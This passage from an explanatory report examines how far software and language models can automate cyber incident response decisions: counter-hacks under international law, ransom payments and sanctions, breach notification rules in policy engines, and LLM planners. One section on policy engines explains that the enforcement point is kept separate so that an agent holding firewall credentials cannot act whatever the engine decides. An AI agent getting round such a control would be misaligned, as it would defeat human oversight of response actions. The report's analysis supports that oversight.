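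Governments also disagree about when entering another state's systems breaks international law. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised entry into French systems by another state may violate its sovereignty. An automated system that another state used to delete malware from a French server could therefore be breaking international law in France's view but not in Britain's.

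A state may have an excuse for an otherwise unlawful act if the act is a countermeasure, meaning a response to another state's earlier wrong. The Articles on State Responsibility set the conditions for countermeasures.

| Condition | What an autonomous system would have to establish | Could it do so from security data? |
|---|---|---|
| A prior wrong | The attack broke an international obligation | It could measure the damage, but the legal threshold is disputed |
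| Attribution to a state | A state agency carried out the attack, or a group under the state's direction or control did | Rarely, because the evidence is mostly intelligence |
| A proper purpose | The action aims to make that state stop or make amends, not to punish it | No |
| Notice | The victim state has demanded that the other side stop, announced its response and offered to negotiate, unless the case is urgent | It could check for a record of notice, but someone has to judge urgency |
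| Proportionality | The response is commensurate with the injury, given its gravity and the rights at stake | Partly, because the effects on foreign systems are hard to know beforehand |
| Reversibility | As far as possible, the other state can go back to normal relations afterwards | Often, for the technical effects |

Suppose a government's defence software finds a server in another country sending commands to malware in its power grid. The software can confirm within seconds that the commands are real, and can choose an action that staff can undo, such as suspending a process on the server. But it cannot determine whether the server belongs to a foreign intelligence service or to a hospital whose server the attackers have hijacked.

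In 2014, Edward Snowden described a National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind to *Wired*. He said it would detect incoming attacks and fire back automatically. He warned that an attacker in one country could route an attack through another, and the United States might end up striking a hospital there. The agency did not confirm his account, but the same risk applies to any system that retaliates automatically.

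Blaming the wrong attacker has serious legal as well as practical consequences. The International Law Commission's commentary warns that a state taking countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If it has blamed the wrong state, its countermeasures are themselves a legal wrong. With the 53% figure from the earlier example, that would happen almost half the time.

The requirement to notify the other state first also slows countermeasures. The articles allow urgent countermeasures without notice, and Britain has said it is not always obliged to give warning, since doing so could expose sensitive capabilities. But an autonomous system built to act within seconds would have to treat nearly every case as urgent, so the exception would become the normal procedure.

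Legal scholars disagree about how much autonomy matters. Schmitt argued in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) that autonomy raises few new questions about the rules on sovereignty and intervention, because the same tests apply whether a person or a machine selects the operation. On that reasoning, a government could automate a counter-action if it could show the system met the ordinary conditions.

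Samuli Haataja's *Cyber operations and automatic hack backs under international law on necessity* (2024) examines a different legal basis. Necessity can excuse an action that protects an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The state invoking it does not have to show that another state was behind the attack, which removes the most difficult factual condition. But the action must be the only way to protect the interest, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. The software would therefore have to determine whether a telephone call to the server's owner would have worked, and what else depended on the server.

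For the power grid, blocking the server's commands at the country's own network boundary would usually stop most of the damage without entering anyone else's system. A counter-action against the server is therefore useful only if it prevents harm that blocking would not. Malware that no longer needs outside commands may still do a lot of harm after they are blocked, but disabling the server would not stop it either.

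### Paying a ransom without knowing who receives it

A company considering a ransom payment will ask whether its backups work and what the attackers might publish. It also has to ask who would receive the money, though criminals take care to hide their identities.

American sanctions forbid payments to the people and groups on the Treasury's lists. In a 2021 advisory, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) warned that it may impose civil penalties on a payer who did not know, and had no reason to know, that the recipient was under sanctions. It treats good security before the attack and prompt reporting to the police as reasons for leniency. A company can apply for a licence to pay, but OFAC refuses by default. Since June 2022, Britain has also been able to impose civil penalties for sanctions breaches without proving that the payer knew of the breach.

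Software can compare a name or a cryptocurrency address with a sanctions list in a second, and a match should stop the payment. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the recipient isn't sanctioned, because criminals can create a new address for each victim. They can also disguise who they are. Evil Corp, a Russian group that the Treasury sanctioned in 2019, kept renaming its ransomware, and in 2021 passed one version off as another gang's.

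Checking a ransom demand against a sanctions list may reduce the payer's risk only slightly. As an invented example, suppose sanctioned groups are behind 50 of every 1,000 ransom demands, and the check catches 10 of those 50 with no false matches. Of the 990 demands that pass, 40 still come from sanctioned groups, so the risk has fallen from 5% to about 4%.

A policy engine should therefore be able to refuse a ransom payment but not approve one. Forensic investigators may recognise a group from its code or its way of negotiating, and the police may know more than they can publish. Calling the police may provide information that isn't on any list, and may also lead to leniency later.

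Governments are adding other rules on payment. In July 2025 the British government said it would go ahead with a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other organisations would have to tell the authorities before paying, so that officials could warn them if a payment might break sanctions law. The ban needs legislation, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not include it when introduced that November.

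Supporters of the ban on ransom payments argue that criminals will lose interest in victims who cannot pay. Critics worry that a hospital without working backups would have no legal way to buy back its records. Software could easily enforce a total ban on payments by listed bodies, because it would only have to check whether the payer was on the list. But if ministers could make exceptions in emergencies, someone would have to judge what counted as an emergency.

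Australia does not prohibit ransom payments as such, but it requires some organisations to report them. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and those responsible for certain critical infrastructure, have had to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it or learning that someone has made it for them. Reporting does not excuse a payment to someone under Australian sanctions, and it cannot prevent one because the report is due only after the payment.

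### The decryption key that the FBI withheld

In July 2021 some ransomware victims were deciding whether to pay for a decryption key that the FBI already had. The Russian-speaking gang REvil had attacked them through software that the Florida company Kaseya makes for firms that manage their clients' computers. The attack compromised between 800 and 1,500 businesses, according to the House Oversight Committee (2021).

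Ellen Nakashima and Rachel Lerman reported in the Washington Post that September that the FBI had obtained a key to unlock the files by gaining access to the gang's servers, and had kept it for almost three weeks. According to The Hill's summary of their account, *FBI withheld decryption key for Kaseya ransomware attack for three weeks*, the FBI and other agencies were preparing to knock REvil offline, and giving victims the key could have alerted the gang. But REvil's sites went offline before the operation began, and Kaseya received the key on 21 July.

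Members of both parties objected. In SC Media's *Langevin to FBI*, Representative Jim Langevin compared the victims to a business on fire. Police might worry that firefighters would destroy evidence of arson, he said, but nobody would suggest letting the building burn. James Comer, the senior Republican on the Oversight Committee, complained that agencies did not consider how much such decisions cost businesses. The committee's letter mentioned schools and hospitals that had lost time and money during the pandemic.

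The FBI gave two defences of the delay. Its director, Christopher Wray, would not discuss the case in detail but said the bureau had to test such tools before releasing them, to make sure they would not make things worse. Vorndran made the same point about the Kaseya key, which criminals had written. He also compared the delay to a slower medical treatment, which he said people would accept for a relative, despite some discomfort, if it could eradicate the disease. According to MeriTalk, he did not deny the delay and said an interagency group was trying to get the widest possible effect from the key.

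These defences justify different delays. Testing would have taken time even without a planned operation, but it would not have required secrecy. The need for secrecy was strongest until REvil's sites went offline on 13 July, and the victims waited another eight days after that. But officials could not be sure that the gang had gone for good, and it returned in September.

Later events somewhat support the FBI's case. Reuters reported in October 2021 that when REvil restored its systems from backups, it unknowingly restarted some that law enforcement already controlled. An operation involving several countries then forced it offline. Secret access had helped, but the public record does not show that releasing the key earlier would have ended that access. The benefit came too late for businesses that had rebuilt their systems or paid the ransom in July.

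Neither the executives nor the security software at a victim company could have had any information about the key, so letting the executives decide instead of the software would not have filled that gap. The few officials who knew about the key were also weighing harm to current victims against harm to future ones, with no agreed way to compare the two.

### Google and the counterterrorism operation

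Google had the opposite problem, because its staff reportedly knew the fact that outsiders lacked. Its Project Zero team looks for zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. In January, Google Project Zero (2021) described a campaign, discovered in early 2020, in which "a highly sophisticated actor" planted attacks on websites its targets were likely to visit. In March, Stone (2021) reported that the team had found seven more zero-days in October 2020, used in a second campaign against Android, Windows and Apple's iOS. The hackers had used at least 11 zero-days across the two campaigns.

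Patrick Howell O'Neill then reported in MIT Technology Review that the hackers were "Western government operatives actively conducting a counterterrorism operation". *Google's Project Zero Finds a Nation-State Zero-Day Operation* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the article's finding that Google's teams knew who the hackers and targets were and left this out of their posts. O'Neill could not establish whether Google had warned any government before acting.

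His article is the main source for the counterterrorism claim, and later accounts depend on it, including CCDCOE's *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*. The article did not identify the government. As Gizmodo pointed out, the public also does not know which threat the operation was investigating, so it is hard to judge whether Google was right.

Critics think Google made a decision that belonged to governments. Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* quotes the security researcher Michael Coppola, who wrote that Google had "unilaterally destroyed" a Western ally's capabilities and shut down its operation. If agents were using the disclosed flaws to follow people planning an attack, losing access could have led to deaths. The decision also divided Google's staff, some of whom argued that counterterrorism operations should not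 be disclosed.

The main argument for fixing the flaws is that nobody can reserve a flaw for friendly governments. Verdict gives the example of WannaCry, the malware that crippled parts of Britain's National Health Service in 2017 using a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been exploiting in secret. Pixel Envy accepts that exposing an operation could be catastrophic, but similarly argues that the wrong people will eventually find or obtain any flaw left open. Google also has users in every country, including some that would not regard a Western intelligence service as friendly.

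The second argument seems to support fixing the flaws more strongly than it supports Google's other actions. Delaying the fixes would have left billions of devices open to anyone who found the same flaws. Publishing a detailed account was less urgent, because users who had installed the fixes did not need it. The hackers returned in October with seven new zero-days, which suggests that losing the first set interrupted their work but did not end it.

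A playbook could have carried out the repair, because the condition for it, that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the company's product, is factual. Google's staff reportedly knew the diplomatic facts and followed their usual policy anyway. There is a good case for a fixed rule here, because a company that made exceptions would have to decide which governments counted as friendly and could expect requests from all of them.

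Under such a rule, Google would still have had to decide whether to warn the government privately. A day's notice might have let an intelligence service protect its informants, but it would also have given that service another day to exploit flaws in the devices of Google's customers.

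## Writing the rules down: what a policy engine can and cannot decide

Some of the decisions described so far could follow a fixed rule. OpenAI could have had a rule to phone any government whose systems its agent entered, and any company can refuse to send a ransom to an address on a sanctions list. Once people have written such a rule, software can apply it at any hour without consulting anyone. How many response decisions software can make this way depends on what someone must know or judge to tell whether a rule's conditions are met.

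### How a policy engine reaches an answer

Suppose a response agent proposes cutting a supplier's connection because of a suspicious file transfer. It sends a request to the policy engine instead of sending the command to the firewall.

1. The request arrives with attributes, which are labelled facts such as the action, its target and the alert behind it.
2. The engine adds attributes from other records. The asset list might show that the connection carries hospital orders, and the contract register that the supplier is entitled to an hour's notice.
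3. The engine compares all the attributes with the written rules and returns allow, deny or refer.
4. A separate component, the enforcement point, passes the command to the firewall, blocks it, or holds it until a named person decides.

The enforcement point has to be separate because it holds the firewall's password. An agent with its own copy could cut the connection whatever the engine returned.

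Open Policy Agent is a free, widely used engine that companies mostly run to control access to cloud systems. Its rules can return any result their author defines, so "refer" is as easy to write as "deny". The same attributes and rules always produce the same answer, so staff can test a new rule on last year's incidents before relying on it.

CACAO, a standard from the industry body OASIS, gives playbooks a common format so that different security products can run them. A CACAO playbook can branch on a condition and include steps for a person to carry out. The playbook sets the order of the steps, and a policy engine can check each one before it runs.

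### The GDPR reporting duty as a rule

The rule below covers the duty to report a personal data breach to a data protection authority. It treats staying silent as the proposed action because the law restricts silence.

```
PROPOSED ACTION: close the incident without notifying the authority

1. Did the incident affect personal data?              FACTUAL
     no         -> ALLOW
     unknown    -> REFER to the investigators
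     yes        -> go to 2

2. When did the company become aware of the breach?    EVALUATIVE
     a time     -> deadline = that time + 72 hours; go to 3
     no answer  -> count from the first alert; go to 3

3. Is a risk to people unlikely?                       EVALUATIVE
     yes, with a name and reasons
                -> ALLOW, and record the breach
     no         -> DENY, and open the notification form
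     no answer  -> REFER to the privacy officer
                   12 hours before the deadline:
                   DENY, and open the notification form
```

A full version would also check whether the company controls the data or only handles it for a client, in which case the client has the duty to report.

*Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025) suggests reading the duty as a chain of two impacts, in which the incident compromises data and the compromise then harms people. The factual condition covers the first impact and the last evaluative condition covers the second. Records can usually establish what happened to the data, but the possible harm to people has to be predicted.

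The table runs the rule on two invented incidents at a language school.

| | Mining software on a test server | Intruder in a teacher's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| What the logs show | A program was using the server to mine cryptocurrency and contacted no other school system. | Someone logged in from abroad with a stolen password and stayed for 40 minutes. |
| 1. Personal data? | No. The asset list shows only made-up student records. | Yes. The mailbox holds messages about 600 students. |
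| 2. Aware when? | Not needed | Either Tuesday at 09:30, when software flagged the login, or 14:00, when investigators confirmed it |
| 3. Risk unlikely? | Not needed | No answer. Most messages concern timetables, but some have passports attached, and the logs do not show which ones the intruder opened. |
| Result | Allow | Refer to the privacy officer. If nobody answers, the form opens on Thursday at 21:30. |

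The engine settles the first incident in well under a second, but its answer is reliable only if the asset list is accurate. If a developer copied real student records onto the test server last month and nobody updated the list, the engine will close a reportable breach with no sign that anything is wrong.

Two careful privacy officers could disagree about the second incident. One might think an intruder who stayed for 40 minutes was probably looking for passports, while the other might notice that the intruder spent the time sending spam. The policy engine can't settle the disagreement, but it can make sure one of them decides before Thursday night.

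### What software can fill in unaided

Working out a deadline is arithmetic once someone has supplied the starting time, and choosing the recipient mostly means looking up a country in a table. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) shows how much law fits into such a table. It answers 50 questions about timing, types of data, recipients and other matters for all 50 US states and the District of Columbia. A database can easily store the resulting 2,550 answers, which are too many for a responder to remember.

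Software can also draft much of the form. *Accelerating Incident Response* (Arrus, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from malware found on a company's device. A classifier first predicts whether the malware steals data, and its predictions were correct for 96.7% of the test samples. The system then runs the malware in a sealed environment with a simulated internet and records what it does. Finally, a language model turns the recordings into entries for the Italian data protection authority's form.

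Arrus and colleagues demonstrated the whole process on one sample and did not measure how often the entries were correct. A person has to review the form and submit it. Some entries also need facts that can't be learned from the malware. The GDPR requires a company to report, as far as it knows, the approximate number of people affected and the likely consequences for them. Running malware in a sealed environment shows what it tries to take, but it doesn't show whose records were on the infected device.

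### Vague legal terms

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a family car, but it is much less clear whether the rule covers an ambulance, the example in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026). Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, where a judge has to use discretion.

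The GDPR's phrase "unlikely to result in a risk" also has a core and a penumbra. A stolen payroll file with readable bank details is in the core, since no sensible lawyer would call the risk unlikely, but the teacher's mailbox is in the penumbra, where the wording doesn't settle the answer.

More careful drafting would not always help, because legislators often leave terms vague on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that words such as "reasonable" and "fair" let courts decide case by case, and argues that nobody can break such words down into well-defined factors. That claim seems too strong for breach reporting, where European regulators have published factors for judging the risk. These include how sensitive the data is, how easily someone could identify the people in it and how many people are affected, but listing the factors does not determine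 how much weight each one should get.

Software can still check how a person reached a judgement without making the judgement itself. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives the example of a court balancing several rights. Software could verify that the court's argument covers every right affected and that each step follows from the last. A policy engine could likewise refuse a "yes" at step 3 if the privacy officer had written nothing about the passports. This would catch carelessness, but an officer could address every factor and still reach a bad conclusion.

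### Facts that nobody recorded

*AI compresses six months of data breach analysis into days*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes a client that lost more than a terabyte of company information. The personal data was scattered through emails, PDFs, ZIP files, photographs and presentations, and ranged from payroll records to much less sensitive material. An asset list would not have shown what was in each file. As the title suggests, AI can now work that out much faster than people could, but a few days may still be longer than the 72 hours allowed.

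A company can fill some gaps in its information by keeping better inventories and searching its files before an incident. But some facts, such as what a thief will do with a stolen passport, do not exist yet when the decision is due. Hogan Lovells' *AI-enabled cyber threats* warns that businesses may have to make legal decisions before they have all the technical facts.

Missing facts are also dangerous because of how policy engines handle them. In Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, an attribute that nobody supplied is "undefined", and the word "not" turns an undefined value into "true". If a rule lets software close an incident when the server does *not* hold personal data, the engine will allow the closure even if nobody has checked the server. Authors can prevent this by giving "unknown" its own line, as step 1 of the GDPR rule does, but they have to remember to do so for every condition.

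### Duties that conflict across countries

Suppose an American court orders a company to keep an intrusion secret while the police watch the intruder, but the GDPR requires the company to warn its European customers without undue delay. Access-control systems commonly resolve conflicting rules by letting "deny" override "allow", because refusing access is usually the safer mistake. That does not work here because the company breaks the law whether it warns customers or stays silent.

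Many apparent conflicts disappear if the rules specify who receives the information. For example, a confidential report to an authority may be compatible with an order against publicity. For the remaining conflicts, lawyers can rank the duties beforehand or configure the engine to refer the case to a person whenever two rules give opposite results.

Someone first has to notice that two countries' rules conflict. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) tested this on 101 pairs of rules from the life sciences, a field with many national regulators. Two annotators, neither of them a credentialed regulatory specialist, judged whether the rules in each pair agreed, whether they diverged, or whether one jurisdiction had not addressed the matter. They gave the same answer for 90% of the pairs. They nearly always agreed on which matters a jurisdiction had not addressed, but were less consistent about whether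 two rules diverged. Breach laws may be easier or harder to compare, but the result suggests that people can identify most conflicts before an incident and will still disagree about a few.

Ranking conflicting duties is harder than finding the conflicts. A company that puts the American order first has decided in advance to risk offending the other government, and it may want to reconsider once it knows which governments are involved and how angry each is likely to be.

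### Laws that change

The proposed extension of the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours would be easy to encode, because an engineer would change one number in the rule and set the date from which it applies. The proposed GDPR changes were still pending in late November 2026, when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations would have to wait for the European Parliament to adopt its position.

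The proposed "high risk" threshold would require much more work, because a missing answer at step 3 would no longer lead to a report by default. Any decisions lawyers had stored for step 3 would also be unreliable, because the lawyers had answered a different question.

Even step 1 requires some judgement when someone has removed names and other identifiers from the records. The Council's text includes a provision on such data, and Lewis Silkin notes that it reflects an existing EU court ruling. Under that ruling, the same records may be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no means "reasonably likely" to identify the people in them.

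### Settling questions before an incident

The best way to address these limits is for people to make many of the judgements in advance and encode the answers. For instance, a privacy officer might decide that losing a laptop poses no likely risk to anyone if its disk is encrypted, the key is safe and a backup exists. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) confirms that encryption can spare a company from having to notify. All three conditions are factual, so the engine can answer step 3 for most lost laptops. The privacy officer still made the judgement, but did so before the incident, without time pressure and with a lawyer's advice.

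Some evidence suggests that written guidance makes judgements more consistent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five language models apply 56 rules from an AI constitution, a set of principles for how an AI system should behave. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement. However, the judges were models rather than lawyers, and they could agree on a wrong answer. Canale's simulation supports the idea more directly, since a policy fixed in advance prevented many of the language model's mistakes.

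Setting rules in advance also weakens the argument that only a person making decisions during the incident can be accountable, because the officer who signed the rule about laptops can answer to a regulator for it.

Stored decisions help most when incidents repeat. Suppose a company has 100 breaches of personal data a year, mostly lost devices and emails sent to the wrong address. If stored decisions cover 70 of them, the privacy officer has 30 left to judge. Stored decisions help much less with questions that rarely come up, such as whether an incident is material. They can also fail to account for an unusual detail in a familiar kind of case, such as a lost laptop with its password taped to the lid.

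### Using a language model for the evaluative conditions

A language model could read the incident file and answer step 3 itself. There is little direct evidence on whether models can apply breach law, and some of it comes from RadarFirst, which sells breach-notification software. Its *Why Generic LLMs Fall Short in Breach Notification Compliance* reports that a general-purpose model usually identified the applicable laws and their main requirements but was weakest at calculating deadlines. RadarFirst has an interest in that result, but it is plausible, because the model had trouble with when the notification period starts and which threshold applies, and people disagree about those questions too.

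Better studies cover other areas of law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on the EU AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, some with deliberate breaches of the law. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply, and so did the ten models.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement with the median was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.651 on a similar scale. This comparison favors the model, because a median evens out individual experts' quirks. Still, the experts differed a great deal, giving one credit-scoring system ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A company that replaced a model with a single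 lawyer might not get a more dependable answer.

Some of the models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts' median on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on under 2%. A model with the same bias at step 3 would keep judging risks unlikely. Prompting another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its bias but made its ratings less accurate. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better.

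Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested more recent models on criminal cases. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case: the court's actual decision, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relied on grounds the law did not support. The researchers measured which judgment a model's outcome most resembled. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's decision in 120 of 128 cases and named the exact charge in 114.

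Seven of GPT-5.6's eight misses were closest to the rigid judgment, and the other commercial models also tended to err towards the statute's default outcome. The GDPR's default is to report, so such a model would send some unnecessary reports and miss few necessary ones. Three open-weight models, which a company can run on its own computers, erred more often towards unsupported grounds. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, matched the court in only 55% of cases, but in 85% when Tu and colleagues added agents that established each element of the offence separately.

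These cases were in one respect easier to decide than a breach, because the researchers gave the models the candidate statutes and comparable precedents. A privacy officer has fewer precedents, since authorities publish little about breaches where they took no action.

Models may be steadier than people where the rule is clear. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had slightly influenced the judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, where models made no mistakes and judges were inconsistent. Posner nevertheless thinks this rigidity may be a weakness, since law students apply the law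 the same way and few people would want them as judges.

Some rigidity could be useful in breach reporting, because the privacy officer works for the company that a report would embarrass, and a model need not be biased toward protecting that company. Posner's other objection, that for a close call "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," is harder to answer.

The results also depend on the country and on how the question is phrased. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models cited the right GDPR article 94% to 100% of the time, but the right article of Saudi Arabia's data protection law only 6.5% to 40% of the time. Most of the errors were wrong article numbers given with confidence, so supplying the text of the law should help. *Speaking of Language* (2026) finds that models' readings of legal terms correlate to some extent with people's but can be implausible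 when the question requires a yes-or-no answer, as a policy engine does. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which tested small models on compliance questions, found that reliability varied with the model, the criterion and the prompt in ways that size did not predict. A company would therefore have to test its chosen model separately on each condition.

*AIR*, the response framework for AI agents, already uses plain-language conditions, which the agent evaluates after each step. It caught all 14 incidents in which an agent copied sensitive files, but only 22 of 30 in which an agent wrote biased code. *AIR* attributes such shortfalls to ambiguous tasks and to agents that did not actually produce the fault, and recommends that agents report their confidence and refer doubtful cases to a person. This helps only if the reported confidence is accurate, which it often was not in Canale's tests.

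**A company could let a model decide step 3 without human confirmation only when the answer leads to notification.** If the model rates a risk as not unlikely, the engine opens the notification form, and the worst result is an unnecessary report. If the model rates the risk as unlikely, a person has to confirm it, because a mistake would leave people without a warning. This would not suit a materiality decision, where a mistake in either direction can mislead investors.

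### Two designs that combine rules with a model

In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) describe a system for schools and universities in which the language model writes advice but makes no decisions. Fixed rules set the severity of an alert and choose the playbook. The system can contain high-risk cases at once if policy permits, sends medium-risk cases to an administrator and puts low-risk ones on a watch list. It checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time immediately before acting.

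The rules produced the expected severity and playbook in all 30 test cases. Huynh and colleagues then tested the advisory part with and without the model, running ten invented alerts three times each. Without the model, the system filled in the advice from stored records, and all 30 outputs were valid. With the model, only 18 were valid, the checking software had to correct every output, and each took about 38 seconds longer.

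The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the comparison is little evidence of what a leading model would add. The perfect score for the rules shows only that the software followed them in a laboratory, not that their thresholds were right. No administrators used the system on real incidents.

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, would give the model far more authority. Their design, from October 2025, is for tasks that no existing rule covers. An agent states its goal, and a second language model writes a temporary policy listing the tools the agent may use. The model also calculates a risk score R, which can simply be the highest score of any tool on the list, and estimates its own uncertainty v between 0 and 1. In the paper's examples, the request goes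 to a person if

$$R > 8 \quad \text{or} \quad v > 0.6$$

In one example, an agent asks to isolate a compromised database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall scores 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup scores 7, so R is 9.5. With v at 0.75, the request fails both tests and a security analyst has to approve it. In the other example, an agent asks to count new sales leads and post the total in a chat channel. R is 3 and v is 0.1, so the system approves the request automatically.

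Fleming and colleagues made up these numbers to illustrate the design, which they did not build or test. They suggest estimating v by running the model several times and measuring how much its answers vary, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would appear certain.

The risk scores also leave out how outsiders will react, as CISA's definition of regret does. Posting in the chat channel scores only 2, and a message accusing a foreign ministry of an attack might score the same. The company could add a score for each recipient, but someone would have to estimate each one's likely reaction.

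## Modelling scenarios: what can be predicted about outside reactions

A policy engine can use a score for how badly a foreign ministry might take a message, but someone has to supply that score. One way to produce it is scenario modelling, which estimates what may follow from each possible response through calculation, simulation or a role-played exercise. Researchers already model the technical side of an incident with some success. Modelling how people outside the organisation will react is harder, mainly because there is little to check the predictions against.

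### How a response planner works

Planning software usually treats an incident as a decision problem under partial information, in which the true condition of the network stays hidden. The planner takes an action, the network changes, new alerts arrive, and it chooses again. If s_t is the hidden condition at step t, a_t is the action and c is the cost of taking that action in that condition, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

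$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(s_0,a_0) + c(s_1,a_1) + \dots + c(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\right]$$

where T is the step at which the network has recovered. A planner cannot weigh a consequence that its designers left out of both s and c.

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) reduces the network's hidden condition to six yes-or-no questions: whether responders have contained the attack, worked out its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the intruder, closed the way in and restored service. The network has recovered when all six answers are yes, and each step taken to get there counts against the response.

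The planner looks ahead before each step. Suppose ransomware is running on one server:

1. A language model reads the alerts, along with current reports on that malware, and proposes three actions, such as disconnecting the server, copying its disk or wiping it.
2. For each action, the model predicts how the six answers would change, proposes a next action, and continues until all six are yes. It imagines three such recoveries per action.
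3. The planner picks the action with the shortest average recovery and starts again from the new situation.

Wiping the server first should score badly, provided the model predicts that the evidence would be lost.

Hammar and colleagues built a planner using a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware. They trained the model on 68,000 examples. They made the first 500 by attacking their own test network and writing down the right responses, then had two larger models generate the rest. On logs from 25 published incidents, the planner took an average of 13.46 steps to recover, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Without predicting the consequences of its actions in advance, the planner took an average of 20.87 steps.

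The planner in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* uses the same six questions and 50,000 examples from the same dataset. It also predicts the next alerts and compares them with the actual alerts. If they differ too much, GPT-5.2 suggests a more likely account of the attacker's tactics, and the planner starts again from that account.

This planner's 23% faster recovery was measured in actions and penalties, not minutes. Its formulas use minutes, but the experiment counted one unit for each action, an extra unit for a superfluous one, and 20 units for a plan that never reached recovery. GPT-5.2 judged the actions. The planner took about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one graphics processor, while the average criminal intruder moves to a second system within 29 minutes. More processors would shorten the planning time.

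### Who is missing from these planners

Neither planner includes a regulator, a customer, a journalist or a government. The February planner's instructions include avoiding unnecessary disruption to services, which would help customers, but its score does not measure how customers react. Preserving evidence may satisfy a court or an authority later, though in both planners it counts only as a stage of recovery.

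The omission also affects which actions the planner keeps. Hammar and colleagues call an action "hallucinated" if it does not shorten the expected recovery, and they designed the look-ahead to filter out such actions. Phoning a data protection authority changes none of the six answers, so it counts as hallucinated, and the planner would tend to drop it in favour of an action that gets the server running sooner.

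Hammar and colleagues' design is reasonable for technical recovery. They advise that a person check most actions before anyone carries them out, and they suggest adding other performance measures in future. But a company that treated the output as its complete response plan could restore every server without notifying anyone.

It would be easy to add a seventh question, such as whether the company has informed the regulator, and a term in the cost function for an angry reaction, but that term would be much harder to estimate. The February planner can correct itself because alerts arrive soon after each action, while a regulator's reaction can take much longer. Twitter reported its breach late, in January 2019, and learned the size of the fine the following year.

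Reliable training data would also be hard to get. Hammar and colleagues could write 500 reliable examples because they ran the attacks themselves and could see which responses worked. Researchers can't provoke regulators in the same way to record how they react. A language model could generate thousands of reactions, but a planner trained on them would learn the assumptions about regulators already built into that model.

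### When the decision depends on 1% or 5%

The pipeline case shows how precise an estimate might have to be. With p at 0.9, L at $2 million and W at $5 million, the decision rule for acting at once or waiting made automatic shutdown the better choice only if the expected outside cost S was below $1.3 million.

Suppose that a bad public outcome would cost C = $50 million, and that q is the extra chance of it when software acts alone instead of waiting for an informed person. Then S = qC, and the decision changes at

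$$q^{*} = \frac{pL - (1-p)W}{C} = \frac{1.3}{50} = 2.6\%$$

| Extra chance of the bad outcome | Expected outside cost | Automatic shutdown compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $0.8 million better |
| 2.6% | $1.3 million | The same |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $1.2 million worse |

An adviser who calls the outcome "unlikely" could mean either 1% or 5%, and the two figures lead to opposite decisions.

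Past cases could settle the matter if there were enough of them. Hammar and colleagues use a standard bound to estimate how often their model proposes useless actions, and it works for any yes-or-no outcome. After n independent cases, the chance that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by ε or more is at most

$$e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

If 1% of past shutdowns had gone badly, ruling out a true rate of 5% with 95% confidence would take about 940 cases under a bound that is very cautious for rare events. An exact calculation needs far fewer. If the true rate is either 1% or 5%, an analyst with 181 cases could conclude that it is 1% when no more than four went badly and 5% otherwise, and would be wrong less than 5% of the time.

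No pipeline operator has 181 comparable shutdowns to study, and Colonial had almost none before 2021. If 30 operators pooled their records and each faced a shutdown decision once a decade, they would need 60 years to collect enough cases. By then, the attackers, regulators and fuel markets would differ from those in the early cases. The operators would also be using the closure of a small local line as evidence about a pipeline as large as Colonial's.

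Share-price studies pool dozens of breaches to make up for the shortage of cases, but they measure investors' average losses and are little help in estimating a small chance of disaster.

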